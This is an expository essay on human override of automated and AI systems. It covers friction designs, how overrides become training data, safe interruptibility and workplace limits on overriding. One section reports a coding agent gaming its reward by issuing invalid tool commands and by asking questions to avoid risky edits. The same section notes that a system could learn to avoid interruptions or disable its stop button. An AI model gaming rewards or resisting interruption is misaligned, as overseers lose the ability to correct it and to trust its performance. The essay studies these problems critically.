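De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers had heard the allegation, which the tool had not used, and they could look up the county's records themselves, so they could still find the correct information when a score was miscalculated. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Newer staff, who had always worked with a score, might not do as well.

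The study can't show whether the approval requirement helped or did harm. Every worker needed approval to reject a mandatory label, so there was no comparison group that could reject one freely. The requirement clearly didn't prevent all useful overrides, because workers showed signs of correcting overestimated risks mainly in the highest range of scores, where it applied. But it may have discouraged some good overrides along with the bad ones. The recalculated scores are also only improved predictions, so they don't show which children were in danger.

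In a follow-up, Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) found that people using the tool made decisions with much smaller racial and socioeconomic disparities than the algorithm alone would have produced.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes one of the later randomised trials of similar tools. Teams of about five social workers in another US county assessed 4,681 reports. They could see a risk score for a random selection of families and were free to disregard it. Access to the score reduced children's later hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The reduction did not come from investigating more of the children with high scores.

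The algorithm predicted how much risk a child faced. Grimon and Mills think the teams also considered how much an investigation would reduce that risk. For example, a family with a long record might get a high score even though the dangerous relative had moved away. With the score, the teams apparently no longer had to search through the family's history, and the gains were largest in complicated cases.

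*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) found a similar result in a trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score directed more services and foster-care placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment.

Both trials compared people who had a score with people who did not. They support giving good advice to people who are free to decide, but they do not directly test overrides. That would require a group in which the algorithm alone decided, which was neither legal nor practical in Grimon and Mills's trial. Grimon and Mills instead estimated statistically how such a group would have done, and concluded that the teams with the score had probably outperformed it. They also estimated that forcing the teams to investigate every child above a certain score would not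 have produced better results than letting them choose.

Child-protection workers may have done better than the bail judges because they had more information the algorithm lacked, or because they decided in teams. The studies also measured success differently, so they can't show how much each reason contributed.

### Slowing people down before they accept

Designers who want more careful decisions can add friction, meaning effort, delay or extra steps, either before the operator accepts the system's output or before she overrides it. Researchers have mostly studied designs meant to prevent hasty acceptance.

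Many of these designs go back to *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which borrowed the idea of "cognitive forcing" from medicine, where checklists and pauses interrupt a doctor's first impression. In the experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions, a quarter of which named the wrong ingredient. One forcing design showed the suggestion only on request, another asked for the person's own answer first, and a third made people wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. The table gives the results for choosing which ingredient to remove.

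| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs cut over-reliance by a quarter but hardly changed overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these figures imply that people's accuracy on the questions it got right fell from about 72% to 67%. When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs still did much worse than people who had no AI.

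The forcing designs helped some people more than others. On the full task, which included choosing a replacement, accuracy in cases where the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding mental work. Among everyone else, it rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Slowing people down only when they are likely to accept an AI's answer too easily could do less harm than slowing them down every time. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), people each solved 30 problems with a simulated AI. For each problem, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer, made a final decision and learned which answers were right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10, and these ratings predicted their mistakes on the next problem. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When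 their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers tested pauses on people answering science questions, with 30 participants in each group. When a participant's trust was above 8, the software made them wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before they could decide. This reduced over-reliance and improved their decisions. When trust was below 5, the software instead displayed "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before revealing the answer. This was meant to make people take the answer more seriously, but it did not help.

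The "thinking" message failed even though one of Buçinca and colleagues' successful designs also made people wait for the AI. In that design, participants had not yet answered, so they could use the time to work on the problem. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants had already answered and had nothing new to think about. The message was also untrue, because the AI was doing no extra reasoning.

Srinivasan and Thomason also found that when trust was high, explaining why the AI might be wrong reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% across three kinds of test. Showing these explanations every time helped less. A product using this approach would therefore need a measure of its user's trust, but the researchers could not estimate trust accurately from behaviour alone. Asking users about their trust after every decision would itself add friction.

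In both studies, the delays slowed rejection as well as acceptance. Waiting was harmless for the participants, but it could be dangerous for an operator trying to stop a robot arm.

Friction also works badly when people spend their effort getting around it. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) asked 24 people to write short texts with an ordinary chatbot and six deliberately awkward versions. One version required prompts of at least 20 words, another hid its reply unless the user held down four keys, and a third answered only with questions.

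All six versions increased people's workload and writing time, and made them feel that the text was more their own. On average, writing with each version took longer than writing without AI. The version that asked questions improved people's memory of their own text the most. With the version that required long prompts, one participant padded them with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies.

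This small study tested writing, not overrides, and it didn't measure whether people caught errors. But it suggests that friction is more useful when the extra effort is part of the task. For example, asking a doctor which symptom the AI's diagnosis fails to explain makes her examine the diagnosis, whereas making her hold down four keys only frustrates her.

### Slowing people down before they override

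One argument for making overrides slower or harder is that many overrides are bad decisions. A short delay might have stopped some of the bail judges from reacting to a striking detail, and it would have done little harm where a decision could wait. Adding a delay or an extra step also makes sense when the override is dangerous or hard to reverse, such as turning off a safety system or deleting an agent's work.

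But friction helps only if it removes overrides that do more harm than good. The vending worker's four weaker ideas, each right 35% of the time, lost the company 12 units when a right override gained as much as a wrong one lost. If missing an error did five times as much harm as a needless override, the same four overrides would gain 44 units on average, and discouraging them would be a mistake. An employer deciding whether to add friction therefore needs to know how harmful missed errors and needless overrides are, as well as how often overrides are right.

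Overriding may also already expose people to more blame. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared judges' bail decisions with and without a recommendation. A lenient recommendation made judges 30% to 40% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to recommendations partly protecting judges from blame if a decision turns out badly. A judge who overrides gives up this protection, so she may need a stronger reason to override than to agree, even when both take one click. Adding a delay or a required written reason only to overrides would widen this gap.

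Delay can also make the intervention less effective. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised trial with 647 customer-service workers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in August 2024. About half supervised an AI agent that handled simple customer chats, and took over when it failed. Software alerted them when a chat seemed to be going wrong, and they could also step in on their own judgment.

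Human takeovers preserved service quality when the AI couldn't solve a problem. They worked less well when the software alerted a worker because the customer was already frustrated. Workers then sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution. When workers chose to step in before the customer became frustrated, they put in more effort and quality fell less. Angry customers are harder to satisfy whenever the takeover happens, so timing may not explain the whole difference. Still, an extra confirmation step would have delayed more takeovers until after the customer was frustrated, when they helped least.

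These results support making overrides somewhat harder when the system is clearly better than its operators, needless overrides do about as much harm as missed errors, and the decision can wait. A cap on the number of overrides may then work better than making each override take more effort, provided that operators can compare cases and errors rarely occur in groups. Overrides should be quick when harm is close or irreversible, when the operator has information that the system lacks, or when missing an error is much worse than overriding needlessly. For example, a hospital could make doctors pause briefly before accepting a risky recommendation but let them reject it immediately, as long as rejecting it does not leave the patient untreated.

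That arrangement is possible only if the system waits for an answer. Someone watching an agent run freely accepts its actions by doing nothing, so a designer can't delay acceptance without making the agent stop and ask. In such systems, any friction for the human makes it harder to intervene, which is a good reason to keep friction low.

Any rule limiting overrides needs an exception for system failures. The fault in Allegheny County affected many families at once, and workers could have reached a cap based on the tool's normal error rate just when they most needed to override it. If many operators suddenly reach their limit, the employer should lift it and check the system.

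## When the system learns from overrides

An override can change how an adaptive system handles later cases, though not always in the way the operator intended. If the sepsis software had learned from Adam Hart's refusal, it might have become more careful with dialysis patients, as he would have wanted. But a record of one refused alert would fit other lessons equally well, such as flagging fewer patients with low blood pressure, which would be dangerous because low blood pressure is a common sign of severe sepsis.

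### One case or every later case

Herrmann calls a change that lasts beyond a single case a reconfiguration, and thinks rare interventions don't call for one. If a driver needs to keep a self-parking car off the soil around a tree just once, she can intervene. If the tree stands beside her usual parking space, she would have to intervene every day, so a permanent adjustment makes more sense. Similarly, if a truck driver suspends the brake assistant at every motorway junction, the assistant could suspend itself there and give a clear warning in the cab.

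Herrmann wants people to review such changes because a repeated intervention reveals a problem but not its cause. The car may drive onto the soil because it lacks a suitable sensor or because the software misreads the data, and each fault needs a different repair. The system can propose a change, and users can make small ones themselves, but people should make the final decision, with help from those who intervene most often. If a model retrains itself on recorded interventions, Herrmann suggests that an expert might have to approve the result before it takes effect.

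Operators need to know whether an override applies only once or also changes the system's later behavior, because they can mistake either one for the other. A warehouse manager who delays an order until a storm has passed intends a one-time exception, but if the software learns from the delay, it may hold back the same goods next month in fine weather. A nurse who wrongly believes that her override taught the software to account for dialysis may stop checking for that error.

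One remedy is to let people choose whether the system learns from an override. On Herrmann's office coffee machine, for example, the display could let them apply an adjustment to this cup or to all later ones. When there is no time to ask, limiting the override to the current case is the safer default, since an unwanted lesson can make many later decisions worse. Reviewers can still find recurring overrides and make them permanent.

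### From override to training data

A system that learns from its operators usually goes through the same loop:

1. The system makes a decision or a suggestion.
2. The operator lets it stand or overrides it.
3. Software records her response as evidence of whether the output was good.
4. Developers, or an automatic process, use the records to change the system, which then makes the next decision.

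Cursor runs this loop on a very large scale with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The company trains the model by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives numerical rewards for them. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making none. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability $p$, its average reward is

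$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does better to suggest something only when $p$ is above 25%.

The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes and the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, so nearly all the benefit came from the model making fewer suggestions that programmers would reject.

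The designer of such a loop also has to decide what it means when the operator does nothing. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* is a guide to building a similar loop, in which the system records a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. An agent that runs freely has the opposite default, because its actions stand unless somebody stops them. A programmer who was away answering the phone would therefore be treated as rejecting a suggestion in the first system and approving an action in the second, without having judged either.

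### How unused overrides corrupt the record

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. Operators doubt 60 of the 100 errors but override only 15, because the control is laborious. The log then records the other 85 errors as accepted. With an easier control, the same operators would have the same doubts but make 50 overrides.

| What happened to the 100 errors | Laborious control | Easier control |
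|---|---|---|
| Operators overrode them | 15 | 50 |
| Operators doubted them but let them stand | 45 | 10 |
| Nobody doubted them | 40 | 40 |
| Recorded as accepted | 85 | 50 |

If all 100 errors are of one kind, such as false alerts for dialysis patients, a system trained on the log can learn to keep making them. Suppose the system repeats whatever operators accept more than half the time. With the harder control, operators accepted 85% of these alerts, so the system would continue to issue them. With the easier control, they accepted exactly half, which gives no clear signal either way. If the log had recorded all 60 doubts, the system would have learned to stop.

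Developers can also misread the log. If they treated every accepted decision as correct, they would put the system's accuracy at 98.5% with the laborious control, when it is really 90%. Once the control became easier to use, overrides would more than triple and the unchanged system would appear to have got worse. A company that took a low override rate as a sign that its system worked well would have a reason to keep the laborious control.

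The example so far assumes that operators never override a correct decision, but an easier control may lead them to do so more often. Suppose they needlessly override 5 correct decisions with the laborious control and 40 with the easier one. The log then contains 90 misleading records with either control. The easier control produces fewer misleading records only if it adds fewer than 35 needless overrides.

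Many human corrections don't help. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots that were learning three tasks, and took over when they judged it necessary. They tended to step in when the robot had stalled, which suggests they noticed real problems. But the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, measured against a reference for each task. The researchers therefore argue for using corrections as soft guidance, not as proof of the right action.

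A late override can also mislead a learning system. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) describes a method that gives human interventions extra weight and treats the robot's behaviour just before them as poor. This is sensible if people react promptly. But if the method marked down the last three seconds before a takeover, and the operator needed five seconds to reach the control, it would penalise what the robot did while she was reaching and miss the original mistake.

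### Recording doubt and checking accepted cases

The simplest remedy is to let operators record a doubt about a decision without overriding it, for instance with a button. In the example, this could recover up to 45 of the 85 errors in the laborious log. The button has to take almost no effort to use and expose nobody to blame, or people will avoid it for the same reasons they avoid overriding. Developers should also store doubts separately from rejections, since an operator who is 30% sure of an error hasn't said that the decision was wrong.

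Even an easy-to-use override button cannot reveal the 40 errors that nobody doubted. To find them, an employer can have experts check a random sample of accepted decisions. With the laborious control, operators accepted 985 decisions, of which 85 (8.6%) were wrong. A reviewer who checked 100 of them would typically find eight or nine errors, but the count could range from about three to 14 by chance, so a precise estimate needs a larger sample. Reviewers should reach their own answer before they see the system's, because seeing it first could sway them as it did the operators.

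Developers could also change how much weight the system gives to an acceptance. Learning that an operator accepted a decision lowers the chance that it was wrong from 10% to only 8.6% with the laborious control, but to 5.3% with the easier one. *MILE* (2025) records a robot's steps both with and without intervention, and models how the operator decides to intervene based on her prediction that the robot will fail. In principle, such a model could give little weight to a lack of intervention from an operator who seldom intervenes. It would have to distinguish an operator who is reluctant to intervene from one who rarely sees a problem, which is difficult without asking her or reviewing some cases.

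### Trust after giving corrections

Correcting a system can change what the operator thinks of it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people three rounds of 30 images in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. About half of them corrected the boxes, believing the system would learn from their corrections between rounds. A 45-second pause for "updating" made this more believable. The others only marked each result as right or wrong, and the researchers told them their answers were for later analysis.

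The system did not learn from the corrections. The researchers had fixed its accuracy in advance, so that it rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%, and everyone saw 18 errors in total. People who corrected the boxes still trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even when it improved. Participants noticed whether it was getting better or worse, but this had no detectable effect on their trust. Giving corrections had a modest effect, explaining only about 5% of the variation in trust. The researchers suspect that people who made corrections remembered the errors better because they had spent longer on them.

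In this experiment, the people who corrected the system also believed it was learning, so the effects of correcting and believing couldn't be separated. Honeycutt and colleagues separated them in a 2026 paper, using two groups from the original experiment and two new ones, with 107 people in total. Believing that the system was learning made no detectable difference. People who corrected the boxes were more inclined to think the system had got worse, but their trust was not significantly lower, although the paper's summary reports a loss of trust. The evidence for that loss therefore comes mainly from the original 2020 experiment.

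In two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, software sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that had most influenced each answer. Some participants edited the list, though which words belong on it is partly a matter of opinion. They trusted the software about as much as those who gave less feedback or none. People in both text experiments thought the software was getting better, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. In the image task, people had thought a system with steady accuracy was getting worse.

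One explanation is that people feel they are shaping the software when they edit a word list, but only fixing its mistakes when they correct a box. But the tasks differ in other ways, and only the word lists gave people any insight into how the system worked. Participants also had to give feedback on every item, whereas operators choose when to override.

Either mistaken impression could harm a learning system. An operator who trusts the system less because she has had to correct its errors may start to override correct answers, and the system would then learn from those overrides. An operator who believes her feedback is working may stop looking for errors that remain.

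### When the system changes after people have learned its faults

An operator who knows where a system fails can compensate for it, but an update can make that knowledge wrong. Suppose an AI reads 100 scans and gets all 80 clear ones right and all 20 blurred ones wrong. A doctor who has learned this accepts its answers on the clear scans and reads the blurred ones herself. She gets 18 of those right, so together they read 98 scans correctly.

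An update then raises the AI's accuracy from 80% to 90%. It now reads the blurred scans correctly but makes ten errors on clear ones. If the doctor carries on as before, she accepts those ten errors and still reads the blurred scans herself. Together they now get 88 scans right, ten fewer than before the update. For this reason, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that updates should stay compatible with what users expect. That can mean choosing an update with slightly lower accuracy if its errors stay where users already check for them.

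People find it hard to judge updates even when their own corrections caused them. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people watched a software agent collect coloured balls on a grid with patches of lava, and corrected its moves. After each of five rounds, the software picked whichever available version best matched the corrections so far. The researchers warned participants that the new version might be worse. Most participants then watched the old and new versions side by side and chose one.

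When the update had made the agent worse overall, people's choices depended heavily on which grid they watched. Those who saw both versions on the grid they had just corrected chose correctly 42.0% of the time, no better than chance. Those who saw a grid where the two versions' scores differed most chose correctly 72.7% of the time. However, people rated the grid they had corrected more highly for showing how their feedback had changed the agent.

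A correction can fix the case that prompted it and still make others worse. In a group that received every update automatically, 74% of updates improved the agent's score on the corrected grid, but only 65% improved its average across 18 grids. Reviewers should test a lasting change on cases that nobody has complained about before it takes effect. A hospital that adjusted its sepsis software for dialysis patients would need to check whether it still detected sepsis in other patients.

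Frequent updates leave people less time to learn a system's faults. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cursor can release a new version of Composer, its coding agent, as often as every five hours. A programmer who discovers a weakness in the morning could be working with a different version by the afternoon. Cursor tests each version for significant declines before release, but a test of overall performance can miss a change in where errors occur. Herrmann's rule that users should always learn of a reconfiguration would help if the notice shows what has changed. Few of the physicians in the earlier trial noticed their system's decline without being asked, so operators can't be expected to notice such changes on their own.

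### Learning to avoid interruptions

A system can learn to avoid overrides without getting better at its task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, trained a simulated lander with a supervisor that triggered an emergency stop when the lander descended too fast near the ground. A method that learned only to avoid stops kept the lander away from the ground, so it never landed.

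A stop rules out one behaviour without showing which one the supervisor wants. If the supervisor stopped every move that differed from the ideal, only ideal behaviour would avoid a stop. When stops are rare, many useless behaviours avoid them too, and a control that is laborious to use makes stops rarer. Pronovost and colleagues' method penalises both stops and departures from the system's original behaviour. The system trained this way landed successfully, but the method depends on the original behaviour being roughly right.

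Composer learned similar ways around its training signals. Cursor at first discarded records in which the model had issued an invalid command to a tool, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail and avoid the penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. A user would probably have seen the extra questions as a sign of care. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures, and the second by changing the reward after noticing that the model was editing less.

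Interruptions can bias a system even when they have nothing to do with its mistakes. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, a trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, which is less than the 0.6 for sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner still wants it to bring in boxes on dry days. More worryingly, a system could learn to disable its stop button.

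Orseau and Armstrong want a system to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, a property they call safe interruptibility. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the system's own behaviour, as if it had chosen to stop. If a robot instead recorded an interruption as having tried to carry a box and earned nothing, it would undervalue carrying boxes.

Whether this is enough depends on how the system learns. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action, it moves the old estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the value of the best action available next:

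$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the new situation, $\alpha$ sets how fast the estimate changes and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. A related method, Sarsa, replaces the best next action with the one the system actually takes:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\right]$$

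Suppose the robot values going outside at 0.9, carrying a box at 1 and stopping at 0, and each task ends after one box. Let $\alpha$ be 0.5 and $\gamma$ be 0.9. The robot goes outside, which earns no reward, and a person immediately makes it stop. Q-learning updates the value of going outside using the value of carrying a box, because that was the best action available, and the estimate stays at $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.9$. Sarsa uses the value of stopping, and the estimate falls to $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.45$. The robot now values sorting boxes more than going outside, so it stays in. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by updating it with an action that the robot would have chosen without the intervention.

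They prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under several conditions:

- The task has a finite number of situations, and the agent can get from any of them to any other.
- The agent keeps trying every action in every situation, while increasingly choosing the one it rates best.
- Rewards stay within fixed limits, and the learning rate falls neither too fast nor too slowly.
- While the agent is learning, a press of the button sometimes has no effect, but the chance of this shrinks towards zero.

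The last condition is needed because a robot that people always stopped at the door could never learn what lies outside. But this condition conflicts with the rules for emergency stops, which must work every time. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, the chance that a press fails at step $t$ is $c/\log t$, where $c$ is at most 1. With $c$ at 1, a press at step one million would still have about a 7% chance of failing, though the operator could try again at the next step. A smaller $c$ makes the button more reliable but gives the robot fewer chances to explore.

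The proof also shows only that any bias from interruptions eventually disappears, so a robot could still behave badly in its first month. Orseau and Armstrong extend the result to an idealised agent that could learn any predictable environment, but nobody could build that agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that when several agents are learning, interrupting one may change what they all learn to do together.

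Current AI agents fall largely outside these conditions. A coding agent can't try every action in every possible state of a program. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether methods that adjust a system's behaviour directly, without a table of values, are easy to make safe. Cursor trains Tab with such a method, which depends on fresh data from the version being updated, so the shortcut that protects Q-learning isn't available in the same form. The 2016 proof therefore doesn't rule out that such systems will resist interruption, though this doesn't show that they do.

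Safe interruptibility also has a different aim from the learning loop. Tab is supposed to learn from rejections, while the warehouse robot is supposed to learn nothing from being carried out of the rain. But if the operator stops the robot because it is about to drop a box on someone, it should learn from that stop. The operator presses the same button in both cases, so the system can't distinguish them unless the operator can report afterwards whether the robot had done anything wrong.

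## How workplace rules and the law make override authority real or empty

An operator who reports why she stopped a robot depends on her employer for time to write the report and for a manager who won't hold it against her. Two employers can therefore buy the same system, with the same override button, and give their staff very different practical authority over it.

### How staff lose the power to override

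In the threshold model, most workplace barriers act by raising the cost of intervening. A heavy caseload does this without anyone having to forbid anything. Suppose a caseworker has 450 minutes a day for her cases. A case takes 12 minutes if she accepts the software's recommendation and 35 if she overrides it, because she has to check the file, write down her reasons and find her supervisor. With $n$ cases a day, the number of overrides she can fit in is at most

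$$\frac{450 - 12n}{35 - 12}$$

She had time for three overrides when she had 30 cases, but she doesn't have time for even one now that her employer has given her 36. Her formal authority hasn't changed, but she can use it only by working late or leaving other people waiting. In the log, she will simply appear to have started agreeing with the software.

Requiring a supervisor's consent doesn't necessarily stop workers from overriding a system. Child-protection workers in Allegheny County needed consent to reject "mandatory" labels, and still rejected about a third of them. If the supervisor answers quickly and often agrees, asking takes a few minutes, but if the supervisor is never available or always refuses, asking is pointless however strong the worker's doubts are.

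Targets for agreeing with the system can do more damage. Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 cases and the employer expects staff to agree with it in 97. A worker who spots all ten errors can correct only three without missing her target. The vending-machine company also limited overrides, but the researchers tested that limit against sales, whereas an employer who sets an agreement target judges work by how often it matches the system's output.

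A speed target can have the same effect without mentioning agreement. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and produced debt notices where the two didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that many employees processed notices without a proper review, under internal policies and targets that prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy.

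If workers are blamed only when they override a system, agreeing with it is the safer choice, as it is for the doctors who fear malpractice suits. The EDPS also warns that organisations may unfairly blame an operator for failing to stop an error that poor design or too many alerts made hard to catch. A worker who expects blame either way has little reason to choose the right decision over the one that is easier to defend.

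Removing all these barriers might still not be enough, because employees who share their employer's priorities won't use an override to resist them. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with advice from an AI. One version of the AI was designed to reduce bias and the other was not. Participants were no more inclined to follow the fair advice than the unfair advice, and employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when those interests were only implied.

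### Profiling in Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, software in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for. According to GISWatch, a publication on technology and human rights, the software scored each piece of information about a person from 0 to 8. Some of the information came from an interview whose questions sounded open-ended but allowed only fixed answers. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that the question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers. The software put 2% of people in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

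Clerks could accept or refuse the software's result. In its report *Poland*, AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions, cites early statistics suggesting that they overrode just under 1 in 100. According to the report, staff mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared repercussions from their supervisors. The Polish labour ministry described the software as advice and left the final decision to clerks, but it also wanted job centres to make more uniform decisions. These aims conflicted because every override made decisions less uniform.

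The EDPS adds that clerks had too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Clerks in those offices had no practical authority to override, although the national rules formally gave it to them.

This mattered more because jobseekers had no right to question or appeal their profile, as Scott, Wang and colleagues (2022) report. In theory, profiling required their consent, but those who refused lost their unemployed status. A clerk's override was therefore the main protection against a wrong profile while the system was in use. Poland dropped the system after a human-rights challenge.

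The obstacles are well documented, but nobody has shown how many profiles were wrong. Even with more time, clerks might not have matched the one-third override rate of the workers in Allegheny County, because those workers had heard an allegation that the tool had not used, whereas a Polish clerk had mostly the same interview answers as the software. But the clerk had also met the person, and may have known that the real obstacle was not among the 22 answers.

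### Risk scores in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. According to the EDPS, an external audit by the Eticas Foundation found that officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The audit also noted that officers could raise the risk level but not lower it. An officer who thought the system had overestimated the risk therefore could not override it, and her case would count as agreement in the 95% figure.

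The rule has a good reason, since underestimating the danger can lead to a death, while overestimating it mainly takes up police time. But it also means that the 95% can overstate how often officers agree with the ratings. Suppose officers disagree with 12 ratings in 100, and think five are too low and seven too high. If they make every change the rules allow, they raise the five and leave the seven, so the record shows 95% agreement when they agreed with only 88%.

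Prison staff in Catalonia use another system, RisCanvi, to estimate a prisoner's risk of reoffending, which can affect parole. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that staff departed from its rating in only about 3% of cases. Staff may have been deferring to the software, but they also supply many of the assessments it combines, so someone who has just judged a prisoner to be impulsive and unsupported has less reason to be surprised by a high score.

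### The lawsuit over care coverage

The US insurer UnitedHealth faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. The families of two deceased patients sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used the estimates in place of doctors' judgment to end coverage too early, and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the estimates. The health news site STAT had reported that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. If managers applied that limit to each patient, staff could extend a predicted 20-day stay by about five hours.

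These are allegations and press reports, not court findings. The company says it uses the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need and bases coverage decisions on Medicare's rules and the terms of the plan. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue, without deciding whether they were true.

The lawsuit's best-known allegation is a 90% error rate, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and no one would know how many of the other 9,980 were wrong. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than most, so 90% is likely too high for denials overall. But many patients may be too ill to appeal, so the small number of appeals doesn't show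 that the other denials were right.

If the allegations are true, the staff had a right to depart from the estimate but could lose their jobs for doing so. The company holds most of the evidence that would settle this: the wording of the targets, the disciplinary records, and how often staff asked for longer stays and managers refused.

### How to read an override rate

The rates in these cases are low, but the reasons for them may differ.

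| System | What staff could do | How often they overrode it | Known obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Accept or refuse the profile | Just under 1% | Too little time, fear of supervisors, local bans |
| VioGén | Raise the risk level | About 5% | No way to lower it |
| RisCanvi | Change the rating | About 3% | Unclear |
| Allegheny County | Reject a "mandatory" label with consent | About a third | Supervisor's approval |

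A low override rate could also mean that the recommendations are good. Suppose two offices each receive 10,000 recommendations and override 100 of them. In each office, 90 of those overrides correct an error.

| | Good system | Poor system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 150 | 2,000 |
| Errors that staff corrected | 90 | 90 |
| Errors that staff let stand | 60 | 1,910 |
| Errors expected in 200 accepted cases | About 1 | About 39 |

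The offices have the same override rate, and their staff are equally accurate when they override, so an auditor who examined only the overrides would find no difference between them. A random check of only 200 accepted decisions, as in the previous section, would reveal a clear difference.

That method needs right answers, which a job centre may not have, because no fact about a person makes her belong in profile II. An auditor can still test whether staff are using their own judgment. If two police officers each match the software in 95% of the same cases, they can disagree with each other in at most 10%, so they must match each other in at least 90%. The auditor could then ask officers to rate the same cases separately without the software. If they match each other in only 75%, the software must be changing their judgments. Clerks who each match the software in 99% of the same cases must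 match each other in at least 98%, and few groups would agree that often unaided on such vague decisions.

This test shows that the software influences officers, but it doesn't show that the influence is harmful, because software that makes officers more consistent may also make them more accurate. The test does rule out the claim that staff reach the same conclusion independently.

Comparing offices would also help. If overrides are common in one office and almost absent in a neighbouring one with similar clients and the same software, the local manager is a likelier explanation than the quality of the recommendations. If overrides fall whenever the caseload rises, the caseload is also a likelier explanation than the quality of the recommendations. An auditor should also ask for the overrides that staff proposed and supervisors refused, which an ordinary log omits.

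### The case for written reasons

Having to write down a reason discourages overrides, and some overrides should be discouraged. For example, a bail judge who is reacting to a striking event may notice that she can't explain why this defendant should be an exception. The requirement also makes it harder for an official to favour a friend or punish somebody she dislikes.

A written reason also leaves a record. A claimant can challenge it, a reviewer can check it, and a developer can learn much more from 40 refused sepsis alerts marked "on dialysis" than from 40 unexplained refusals. The record may also protect the person who wrote it. If a nurse's decision turns out badly, a note made at the time that she had found a dialysis catheter is a better defence than her memory a year later.

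But most of these arguments also apply to accepting a recommendation. A clerk can accept a profile out of laziness or prejudice, and the person who receives it needs an explanation just as much.

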